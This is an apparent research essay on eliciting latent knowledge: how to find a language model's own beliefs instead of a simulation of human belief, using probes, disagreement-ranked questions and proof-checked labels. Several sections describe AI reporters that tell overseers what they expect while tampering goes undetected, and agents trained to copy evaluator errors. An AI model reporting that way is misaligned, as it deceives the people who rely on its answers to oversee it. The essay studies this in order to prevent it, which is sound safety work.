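The argument goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report from the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, that posed the problem named in its title. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. A predictor takes a camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the video that will follow. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

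Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still look good, but the predictor would have to represent the tampering somehow to predict what the camera will show. The researchers therefore consider adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on easy scenarios, where a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can tell what happened from the video and the actions.

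Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal variables into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports its location. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a thief has taken the diamond and left a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the translator answers "No" when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the simulator answers "Yes".

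The direct translator corresponds to the model-belief feature and the human simulator to the human-belief feature. Both have the same loss on the easy scenarios, but if people mislabel any of them, the simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method that fails in even one plausible situation. They do not argue that training would probably produce the simulator.

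### Why better-informed labellers are not enough

An obvious improvement is to get labels from people who know more than the camera shows. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that someone might think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. The operator's label contradicts that conclusion, so it counts against a simulator of the observer.

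However, a stronger simulator could check all 100 flaws, using every concept people have to make the best inference it could from what they see. Christiano and colleagues argue that it would miss the operator's tampering only when the predictor missed it too, and the direct translator would then be wrong as well. So none of the operator's labels would favour the translator. The simulator and the translator would give different answers only later, if the AI used an attack based on physics that people don't know, such as an obscure effect in transistors that corrupts memory.

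AI assistants might teach people that physics. People's new labels would then count against a simulator that has only the old concepts, but not against one that also has the new ones. Christiano and colleagues see a problem even if the assistants are honest, because a model may need far fewer resources to learn to predict something than people need to understand it. For example, training a better predictor of protein structures might take far fewer resources than training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. With limited resources, the labels would not rule out a simulator of people who are as well informed as those resources allow.

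Their last proposal is to search for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve people's predictions. But the picture that predicts best may not contain anything recognisable as a diamond, in which case people could not use it to answer questions about one.

Better labels help even if the researcher still ends up with the human-belief feature. Suppose ordinary observers would be wrong about 2,000 of 10,000 hard questions and well-assisted experts about 200. Better labels would then cut the feature's error rate from 20% to 2%. That may be good enough for someone who just wants answers. It is much less reassuring if an AI system is searching for plans that will get a favourable answer, as in the vault, because the search may find exactly the cases that the experts would get wrong.

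Some inferences also take more computation than the stronger simulator could ever perform. It might get these wrong while the direct translator, which can reuse the predictor's work, gets them right. To use such cases to tell the two apart, people would need to learn the answers without relying on the same inferences.

### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) formalises the argument. It proves that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

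They call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable one, and truthful if it is right. In their setting, an evaluator (a person or an automatic check) gives its best guess at the answer to each question. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*, a more general version of the human simulator.

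The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. The same behaviour is best for both as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes. Outside training, the evaluator is wrong in at least one situation, where the two goals require different answers. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator is still optimal throughout training, so a method that might return any optimal agent might return that one.

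Another of their theorems covers training in which the evaluator makes mistakes. If the agent can predict these mistakes, every agent that is optimal in training copies them. When an agent knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, copying the evaluator earns more reward than telling the truth only if the evaluator is wrong more than half the time on questions the agent can recognise as similar. An evaluator with a random 10% error rate therefore doesn't reward dishonesty, but one that is right 99% of the time overall does if it nearly always misses one recognisable kind of software flaw.

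The main theorem assumes that the training method is indifferent, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could return any agent that is optimal in training. If they had good reason to think their method favoured honest agents, the theorem would not apply. The theorem does not establish how likely an evaluation simulator is, and it does not rule out methods that examine an agent's internals. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that questions refer to these variables unambiguously, and that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. These assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice, so dropping them seems unlikely to make the method work.

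The theorem concerns training, but the same reasoning applies to choosing from a list. A rule that accepts any candidate with the highest score cannot distinguish between two that tie for it. This is true even for candidates that came from the model's activations, if the labels are compared only with the candidates' answers.

### Whether simplicity favours truth

Real training methods tend to find some solutions more readily than others, and Christiano hoped that reporting the truth would be among the simpler ones. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make training favour the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describe the main ideas among 197 entries and give a counterexample to each.

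Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. If two scenes produce the same video but only one contains the real diamond, the simulator gives the same answer for both, while the translator gives different answers. But a simulator could also vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities that people would consider consistent with the video.

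Another entrant proposed penalising abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. For example, a thief might raise a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, taking half as long on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the simulator's answer flips, although almost nothing about the theft has changed. The penalty would favour the translator if small changes in the predictor's state always matched small changes in the world. However, if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting "not" is a small change to its state that may correspond to a large change in the world.

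The counterexamples show only that each method could fail, and several work only if human simulation is much simpler or faster than translation. Linear probes have a more direct problem. If a capable model represents both its own beliefs and human beliefs, as Burns expected, a probe may be able to read each along its own direction, with equal ease. A preference for simplicity works best against rivals that need a lot of extra computation, and in this case the model has already done the computation. The two sets of beliefs may still differ in salience, but in tests by Canavan and colleagues, a professor's stated opinion was salient enough to mislead most methods.

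### Whether honesty generalizes

Christiano suggested settling part of the question by experiment. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) considers a language model that has learned both English and French by predicting text. People who speak only English can use books to check its answers about French grammar and definitions, so they train it on those. The experiment tests whether the model then answers accurately about tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad. Bilingual speakers, who would take no part in the training, would judge those answers.

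He wanted only three to five categories of question, because the real problem has few. People can answer some questions quickly, some with careful thought, and some only with a very thorough analysis, and they never get the rest right. Training can cover the first three groups but not the last, so honesty has to generalize to much harder questions than those used in training.

Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not be enough by itself. He thought the odds would improve if people also rejected implausible answers in the category they could not check. For example, if the question is whether the writer is angry or sad, people can tell that "*en colère* means 'angry'" is the wrong kind of answer. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. One sceptic in the discussion of the post put the chance of a negative result at more than 80%, arguing that optimising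 for plausibility usually produces answers that are plausible but wrong.

Plausibility checks could rule out many bad ways of answering, but a good enough human simulator would pass them all. Christiano also worried that the French test might be too easy, because the training text contains honest answers to questions about French but little convincing nonsense about it. He therefore suggested trying a game such as StarCraft, with no text about the game in the training data.

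### Probes on "quirky" models

The closest experiment with probes is encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". This Alice is reliable, unlike the Alice in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment. On addition problems, for example, a model given the name "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

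The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. The best probe, an ordinary supervised classifier on contrast pairs, ranked a random true statement above a random false one 79% of the time. A probe trained to follow Bob's answers scored 53%, and one trained with correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 87%. The best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores, and this share tended to be higher for more capable models.

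The scores did tie in this case, because the truth on the training questions was the same as what the model was about to say, so the labels could not separate the two. Probes in the middle layers mostly went on to follow the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does almost as well on the training distribution as it does in the best layer. They based this rule partly on the pattern in these same models.

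Unsupervised search did worse. CCS and the top principal component each recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers trained them on Alice's easy questions. They recovered only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions, as the two-stage proposal would normally require, even though the researchers set their signs using correct answers. On one model, varying the prompt wording reduced CCS from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%. Unsupervised probes did have an advantage in that they rarely switched to following the model's output, and their performance on the easy questions was a good guide to how well they would transfer.

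The researchers also built a detector for unusual internal states, using only the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions. The best versions had about a 95% chance of rating a random hard question from Bob as more unusual than a random hard question from Alice. Such a detector might warn researchers when a model's answers stop tracking the truth.

However, people know the answers to all of these questions, including the hard ones, which involve smaller cities and larger numbers, for example. Bob's mistakes come from simple rules, and no well-informed person would make them. A probe that perfectly followed careful human belief would therefore have scored as well as one that followed the truth. The study shows that labels on easy questions, helped by the way models represent knowledge, can often rule out a weak rival such as Bob's answers, but it does not test the strongest rival, careful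 human belief.

Later work by the AI company Anthropic, published in 2026, defines a lie without relying on human belief. The researchers ask a model a factual question in a neutral context, then apply pressure and label a contradictory answer as a lie. Their dataset, which also covers other kinds of dishonesty, has about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. But the labels for factual lies depend on the model believing its neutral answer. A model that repeats a popular misconception both times produces no contradiction to label.

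### Correcting for what the labeller believed

If labels record human belief, a researcher could try to model that belief and correct for it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea for learning what people value from their feedback. In simplified form, a labeller gives behaviour x the rating

F(x) = Σᵢ bᵢ(x) · rᵢ,

where bᵢ(x) is how far the labeller believes that feature i is present and rᵢ is the value of that feature. The behaviour's actual value is

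V(x) = Σᵢ tᵢ(x) · rᵢ,

where tᵢ(x) is how far the feature is really present.

One of their examples is a security flaw in code that the labeller fails to notice. Suppose the code works, which is worth 10 points, so the labeller gives it 10. Taken at face value, this rating suggests that code with the flaw is worth 10. A researcher who knows that the labeller missed the flaw learns only that working code is worth 10. If the labeller notices the same flaw in another working program and gives that program −20, the flaw must be worth −30, so the first program's actual value is also −20.

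This works only if the labeller notices such a flaw at least sometimes. Otherwise the flaw's value could be anything without affecting the ratings. In general, the ambiguity disappears when any change to the values that alters an actual value also alters a rating. Lang and Forré show that the model of the labeller's beliefs need not be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to reproduce both the ratings and the actual values. They propose building it from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data.

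The method would only partly help with choosing a truth feature. If a researcher can predict that people will wrongly answer "Yes" to a question, a "Yes" label no longer counts against the model-belief feature. But it does not count in that feature's favour either, because the labeller would have answered "Yes" whatever the truth was. In the code example, the correction also needs tᵢ(x), which is whether the flaw is really there. The labeller knows how much flaws matter but not where they are, so the correction depends on solving the original problem of finding them.

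### What could break the tie

A researcher could assume that the search or the training favours the model's own beliefs. The quirky-model results partly support this assumption for middle layers, but it is weakest where the model represents human beliefs as directly as its own.

Researchers could also look inside the model for differences that don't appear in its answers. A feature that tracks what humans believe should depend on the evidence available to people, while one that tracks what the model believes should also respond to facts hidden from them. The model may also use the two features differently when it makes predictions.

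The remaining option is to find labels that do not depend on human belief, such as the result of a machine-checked proof or a later event. These labels can contradict what even well-informed people expect. If the model is right on 80% of the questions where the two features differ, the majority of nine independent labels on such questions will match the model-belief feature about 98% of the time.

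## Finding questions on which the candidates disagree

Before looking for labels, a researcher needs to find questions on which the candidates disagree, since labels on other questions can't separate them. The researcher can either rank existing questions by how strongly the candidates disagree or generate new questions on which they do.

### Ranking existing questions

Ranking takes little extra work, because the researcher has already recorded every candidate's answers to a few thousand unlabelled questions in order to count the candidates. A simple score for a question q adds up the gaps between the candidates' probabilities:

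D(q) = Σ |pᵢ(q) − pⱼ(q)|, over every pair of candidates

Here pᵢ(q) is the probability candidate i gives to "Yes". With eight fully confident candidates, a four-to-four split scores 16, because 16 pairs disagree, and a seven-to-one split scores 7. Questions that split the candidates evenly therefore come first, as in binary search.

The idea is much older than language models. *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several learners on the same data and asking for a label where they disagree most. One of its two test problems was the high-low game, in which a learner locates a hidden threshold between 0 and 1 using labels that mark numbers as above or below it. Ten labels on random numbers narrow the interval that must contain the threshold to about 17% of its original length on average. Suppose the learner instead asks about a random number only if two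 random guesses at the threshold, both consistent with the labels so far, disagree about it. Each label then shrinks the interval to 60% of its previous length on average, so ten labels leave about 0.6% of the original.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that the error of a two-member committee falls exponentially if its questions keep yielding at least a fixed amount of information. This result does not carry over directly to truth candidates, because a committee can form new guesses after each label, while labels can only remove candidates from a fixed list.

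Disagreements can also reveal differences that don't show up on an ordinary test set. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations and others read a different model's. The two kinds usually did about equally well on full test sets, but any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. On the factual questions that only one of the two models got right, probes that read the model's own activations did better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. They had no such advantage in maths. Ashuach and colleagues needed correct answers to find these questions, whereas a researcher can find where truth candidates disagree without them.

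The best questions depend on which candidates are on the list. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a way to identify a language model from its one-word answers. Five chosen questions gave 62% accuracy, compared with 39% for five random ones, but with 25 questions the difference shrank to 97% versus 93%. Choosing questions separately from each half of the data produced two lists that shared only four of their first ten questions. A researcher who adds a candidate should therefore rank the questions again.

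The top of the ranking may also be unrepresentative, since a candidate that is right about the most extreme disagreements may be wrong about most of the others. A researcher with enough labels can instead randomly sample from all the questions on which the answers differ substantially, as Turrin and colleagues do in one of their comparison methods. With two candidates, this gives an unbiased estimate of how often each is right when they disagree.

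### Generating new questions

If the existing questions contain few disagreement cases, the researcher has to create more. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this to find out which of nine digit-recognition models was most like human vision. They started from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels until one model saw, say, a 7 but not a 3, and another saw a 3 but not a 7. For two truth candidates A and B and a yes-or-no question, their score reduces to

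c(q) = min(p_A(q), 1 − p_B(q)).

This score is high only if A is confident in "Yes" and B is confident in "No". (Swapping A and B covers the opposite case.) If A gives 1 and B gives 0.5, the score is 0.5. If A gives 0.75 and B gives 0.25, the score is 0.75. The sum of gaps is 0.5 in both cases, although the candidates give opposite answers only in the second.

The researchers showed 30 people 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. A person's answer can't match both models, so each controversial image is evidence against at least one of them. The model that best predicted people's answers overall had learned how images of each digit are distributed, but on the ordinary digits alone it did worse than models that had learned only to tell the digits apart. A researcher who uses generated questions to choose a truth candidate should therefore check the choice on ordinary questions too.

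Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, tried both ranking and generation with language. They asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and compared the answers with those of nine language models. With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, they found no significant differences between the models, and even a table of two-word frequencies did quite well.

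They then searched for sentence pairs on which two models disagreed, and these revealed many differences. For example, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, ranked the two sentences the other way, as did all ten people who saw the pair.

To generate new sentences, they replaced words in a real sentence to lower its probability under one model but not under another. Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", they got "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which was less probable under GPT-2 but not under ELECTRA. Generated pairs separated the models even more clearly, and the three weakest models scored far below 50%.

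More recent work uses language models to write the questions. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models write over 410,000 user requests, each meant to bring two values into conflict. They then scored how strongly the responses of 12 models favoured each value, and found substantial disagreement across most of the models on more than 70,000 requests. To avoid near-copies, they selected requests that were far apart in meaning, preferring those that caused more disagreement. *PromptSplit* (2026) describes a search for categories of prompts on which two models diverge. Such a search could help when truth candidates differ on only one topic, as with the probes that followed Alice's opinion of companies.

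None of these studies compared truth-like features, but a researcher could adapt the method. A language model would write variants of a real question, and the researcher would score each variant by how much the candidates disagree on it. The model would then write new variants of the highest-scoring ones.

### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed a two-stage method for image and text classifiers in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that closely resembles the proposal for truth. In their running example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that detects the animal and one that detects the background both fit all the labels, but they disagree about a cow in the desert, so labelling one such photograph would show which to use.

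In the first stage, they train a network with several output layers, called heads, that share the rest of the network. Each head is a separate classifier. The network learns from labelled source data, such as the photographs above, and from unlabelled target data, in which the animals and backgrounds appear in other combinations. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

L is a head's error on the source labels. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. R is an optional penalty that discourages a head from giving the same answer to every target example. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

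The method trains the heads to give independent answers rather than to disagree as much as possible, because a head and its exact opposite disagree on every example but use the same feature. Each one's answer determines the other's, so their mutual information is high. Two independent heads that each answer "cow" half the time still disagree on half the examples.

In the second stage, the researchers rank the target examples by the sum of gaps D, get labels for the highest-ranked ones, and keep the head that is right most often. They used 16 labels by default to choose between two heads. On images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, one label chosen this way was enough, compared with about 32 chosen at random. In tests with birds and celebrity faces, the method did better with 4 target labels than two alternatives did with 128. One alternative added the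 labelled examples to the training data, and the other used them to retrain only the network's last layer.

The first stage was essential. In the bird test, every waterbird in the training images was on water and every landbird was on land. Each classifier's score was its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. Ordinary training scored 7%, training two networks separately and choosing between them in the same way scored 36%, and the full method scored 82%. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same easy feature, so choosing between them helps little.

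The gains were smaller on a misleading feature that occurs naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain. Among patients without a drain, the method raised the classifier's chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737.

The first stage can also miss features. When the researchers combined four images into one, so that four features fitted the labels, two heads were too few. Four heads did better, but the best head for the hardest feature was still only 53% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

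*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the method depends heavily on the unlabelled data. It worked best when the misleading feature gave the right answer on half of the target examples. A rival method that directly rewards disagreement worked best when the misleading feature was always wrong. Away from these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. The researchers always picked the best head in these tests, so better labels could not have prevented the drop. Using more than two heads made no meaningful difference.

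Conditions are much less favourable for finding truth in a language model. Lee and colleagues start with correct labels and train new classifiers, while the proposal for truth starts without labels and searches for features the model already has. A researcher could train two probes on questions people can answer and push them towards independent answers on hard ones, but the model-belief and human-belief features are probably far from independent. If the two features agree on 97% of questions and each says "Yes" half the time, their mutual information is about 0.81 bits out of a possible 1. Training would therefore penalise the pair the researcher wants to find. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that may suit this case better because it trains for disagreement on only some of the new examples.

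Labels are also much easier to get for the animal photographs, because anyone can recognise a cow in the desert. But where the human-belief and model-belief features differ, people's labels tend to match the human-belief feature.

### Nonsense and ambiguous questions

A search for disagreement can produce questions that have no right answer. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte searched for images on which two models disagreed. When both models had learned only to tell digits apart, the images usually didn't look like any digit, and people's answers matched neither model. One of these models had also been trained on images without digits, but it still confidently classified the noise as digits.

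Two truth probes could give confident and opposite answers to a meaningless question. If a labeller has to choose "Yes" or "No" anyway, the label is arbitrary but still counts in favour of one of the probes.

Agreement among labellers does not solve this problem. All ten people who saw one generated pair chose "You can reach his stories on an instant" over "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope". Their agreement is useful evidence about which sentence people find more natural, but ten people could agree on an answer even when a question has no correct answer. Golan and colleagues also warn that people may be inconsistent when two sentences are bad in different ways. It seems safer to make small changes to real questions and let labellers reject any that lack a definite answer.

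Ambiguous questions are harder to avoid, because ranking by disagreement tends to move them toward the top. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions are ambiguous, and two candidates disagree on 50 of those. If the candidates also disagree on 250 of the clear questions, ambiguous questions make up 1% of the full set but about 17% of the questions on which the candidates disagree.

Sometimes the reference answer is flawed. *Doc2CI* (2026), a study of how well language models write configuration files for services that build and test code, examined 86 cases in which some models scored very well and others very badly. In 51 cases, the reference answer was only a fragment, so models that wrote a complete file received low scores. In another 15, the reference was not a valid configuration file. Only 18 cases were due to a broken model output.

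Zhang and colleagues found similar problems with rules when they checked five OpenAI models against the company's published guidelines for their behaviour. All five failed on 5.1% of the requests that caused strong disagreement among them, compared with 1.1% of random requests. Looking more closely, they found contradictions and ambiguities in the guidelines. The three AI models that graded the responses agreed only about 70% of the time, largely because they interpreted the rules differently.

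People sometimes look for disagreement in order to find ambiguity. *When Models Disagree* (2026) directs human effort to public comments that four language models keep interpreting differently, without assuming that one reading is correct. In its test, the human annotator did not see the models' answers. Anyone labelling disagreement cases for truth should likewise not see the candidates' answers, because they could influence the label.

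### An example with 15 labels

Labels are also likely to be least reliable on the questions where the candidates disagree. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, an error rate of 1%. If 60 of those errors fall among 300 questions where the candidates disagree, the error rate on those questions is 20%.

Suppose only the model-belief and human-belief features remain, and they disagree on 300 of 10,000 questions (3%). If the researcher can check the answers to only 5% of those 300, they get 15 labels. Suppose also that the model-belief feature is right on all 15 questions, and the researcher chooses whichever candidate matches the majority of the labels.

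If each label is wrong independently with probability 0.2, the majority picks the wrong candidate about 0.4% of the time. But if the labels come from people who follow the human-belief feature 60% of the time when it is wrong, the majority picks the wrong candidate about 79% of the time. Adding more labels of the same kind raises this error rate, as the table shows.

| Chance that a label wrongly follows human belief | Wrong choice with 15 labels | Wrong choice with 101 labels |
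|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | below 0.1% |
| 40% | 21% | 2% |
| 60% | 79% | 98% |

The researcher would not know which row applies, but the size of the majority is some evidence. If labellers follow human belief 60% of the time, the most likely result is nine labels for the human-belief feature and six for the model-belief feature. If the labels had only random errors, at a rate of 20%, a split of nine to six or closer would occur about 6% of the time. A narrow majority is therefore a reason to doubt the labels, and it may be safer to keep both candidates and leave their disagreements undecided. Labellers who nearly always shared the misconception would produce a wide majority, so a wide majority doesn't prove that the labels are sound.

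A researcher who is short of labels can generate questions whose answers a computer can check. If the two candidates also disagreed on 3% of these, 10,000 questions would give 300 useful labels instead of 15. The candidate that does better on these questions might still fail on other kinds.

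## Trusted labels from computation and machine-checked proof

A computer can supply trusted labels for questions that no person could work out, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so trust in the label doesn't depend on what people believed about the question beforehand.

### Planted problems

The simplest way to get such a label is to choose the answer first and build the question around it. For example, a researcher picks two large primes at random, multiplies them, and shows the model only the product. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. In a small version, the researcher picks 1,009 and 2,003 and shows the model only 2,021,027.

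> Question: Is the smaller prime factor of 2,021,027 one more than a multiple of 4?
> Label: Yes, because 1,009 = 4 × 252 + 1.

The other factor, 2,003, is one *less* than a multiple of 4. Whenever the researcher uses one prime of each kind, the product is also one less than a multiple of 4, so it gives no easy clue about which kind the smaller prime is.

These labels are certain, but they help only if the model can factor the number. For a 600-digit product, the model-belief and human-belief features both match the label only by luck. Anyone with a computer can factor a seven-digit product, and the model may be able to as well. Factoring can therefore separate the two features only for numbers that the model can factor and well-equipped people can't, and there may be none.

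A planted problem can also have an answer that people would confidently get wrong. A quick test for whether a number N is prime raises 2, or another starting number, to the power N − 1 and checks that dividing the result by N leaves a remainder of 1. The number 294,409 passes for every starting number that shares no factor with it, but it isn't prime, because it equals 37 × 73 × 109. If the question is whether 294,409 is prime, the label "No" counts against a feature that tracks what people who rely on this test believe. It doesn't count against a feature that tracks what people who use better tests believe, since those tests quickly show that the number isn't prime.

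### Short certificates

A certificate is extra information that makes an answer quick to check. A recent example comes from the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem in algebra about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. If the Jacobian determinant of such a map is a nonzero constant, the map can be undone near any point, and the conjecture was that it can then be undone everywhere. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge refuted the conjecture for three variables on July 19, 2026.

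> Question: Does every polynomial map from three complex variables to three, with a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant, have an inverse?
> Label: No.

The certificate is a map, which Alpöge found with Anthropic's Fable model. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to all three. Anyone can check where the three points go by substitution. For the second point, xy = −3/2, so the first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

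Finding the map was much harder. Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a typical polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The question also has to specify three variables, because the counterexample left the two-variable case open.

### Certificates for negative answers

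One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every map. Some claims that something doesn't exist also have short certificates, even though certifying them might seem to require searching through every possibility.

> Question: Does 65,537 have any divisor other than 1 and itself?
> Label: No.

The number 3 serves as a certificate that 65,537 is prime. Squaring 3 fifteen times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 65,537 each time, gives 65,536, and one more squaring gives 1. The powers of 3 therefore go through 65,536 different remainders before they repeat, and none of these remainders shares a factor greater than 1 with 65,537. Since they include every positive whole number smaller than 65,537, none of those numbers except 1 divides it.

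Every prime has a certificate of this general kind, although most are more complicated. When a logic puzzle has no solution, a solver can record how it ruled out every possibility, and a much simpler program can check the record. The record may be enormous, but the researcher needs only the result of the check.

### Proofs checked by a program

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The checked proof can be far too long to read. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of certain functions, which bear on how prime numbers are distributed. A person still has to read the statement of the theorem and its definitions,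 but these can be short. The statement of an earlier, weaker result about the same zeros takes nine lines, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

Matrix multiplication gives a complete example. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the usual way takes about n³ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that methods can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

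> Question: Is the exponent of matrix multiplication equal to 2?
> Label: No.

For n = 10,000, n² is 100 million and n^(9/4) is a billion.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes what the Lean proof covers. OpenAI put the statement in a short, readable file for Comparator, a tool that checks that a proof establishes exactly that statement from Lean's three standard axioms. The statement allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, whereas the theorem in the accompanying paper also allows division. This difference hardly matters for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change it over infinite fields, such as the real numbers.

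With other questions, a difference like this could make the label wrong. Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the English question the model reads. A researcher should therefore write the question from the formal statement, then ask a second person to translate the question back without seeing the original statement.

Results without a Lean proof make weaker labels. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 covered 372 open problems, and Leech and colleagues report complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, or about 156. OpenAI later withdrew three papers that had no complete Lean proof, after a sign error was discovered.

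### Where proof contradicted expert expectation

Most of these results can't separate the model-belief feature from the human-belief feature, because mathematicians already believed them. One example is L = BPL, a theorem from the October release which implies that random choices don't let a computer with very little memory solve more problems. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the theorem's truth was never in serious doubt.

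But in at least three cases, experts mostly expected the wrong answer. Before the proof about matrix multiplication, IFLScience reported that most experts thought the exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" in 2, which he did not share because he saw no strong argument for it.

The second case is whole-number multiplication. The fastest known method for multiplying two n-digit numbers took about n log n steps. Harvey (2026), who co-invented it, writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that experts widely believed it to be optimal. OpenAI's model found a method that takes slightly fewer steps. Harvey remarks that most of the other results in the release "were at least supposed to be true". As of October 20, he knew of no Lean proof, so the label was then less secure than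 the one for matrix multiplication.

The third is the unitary synthesis problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The question is whether a quantum computer can carry out any operation efficiently if it can consult a suitable table of answers. The model proved that it can, and Aaronson writes that most researchers had expected the opposite.

Other results are harder to classify. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson (2026) describes how an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős's expectation is on record, but what other people expected is less clear. Experts disagreed about the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately.

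| Question | Proved answer | What experts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Is the exponent of matrix multiplication 2? | No | Mostly yes |
| Can a computer multiply n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps? | Yes | Mostly no |
| Does unitary synthesis have a positive solution? | Yes | Mostly no |
| Is Erdős's unit distance conjecture true? | No | Erdős expected yes |
| Is the Jacobian conjecture true in three variables? | No | Unclear |
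| Is the unique games conjecture true? | Yes | Divided |
| Is L = BPL? | Yes | Yes |

That makes three clear cases and perhaps two more, and there may be others among the 372 problems. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples, but a counterexample contradicts expert belief only if experts believed the claim, and a proof can be just as unexpected. A better count would require checking each problem for earlier statements of what people expected.

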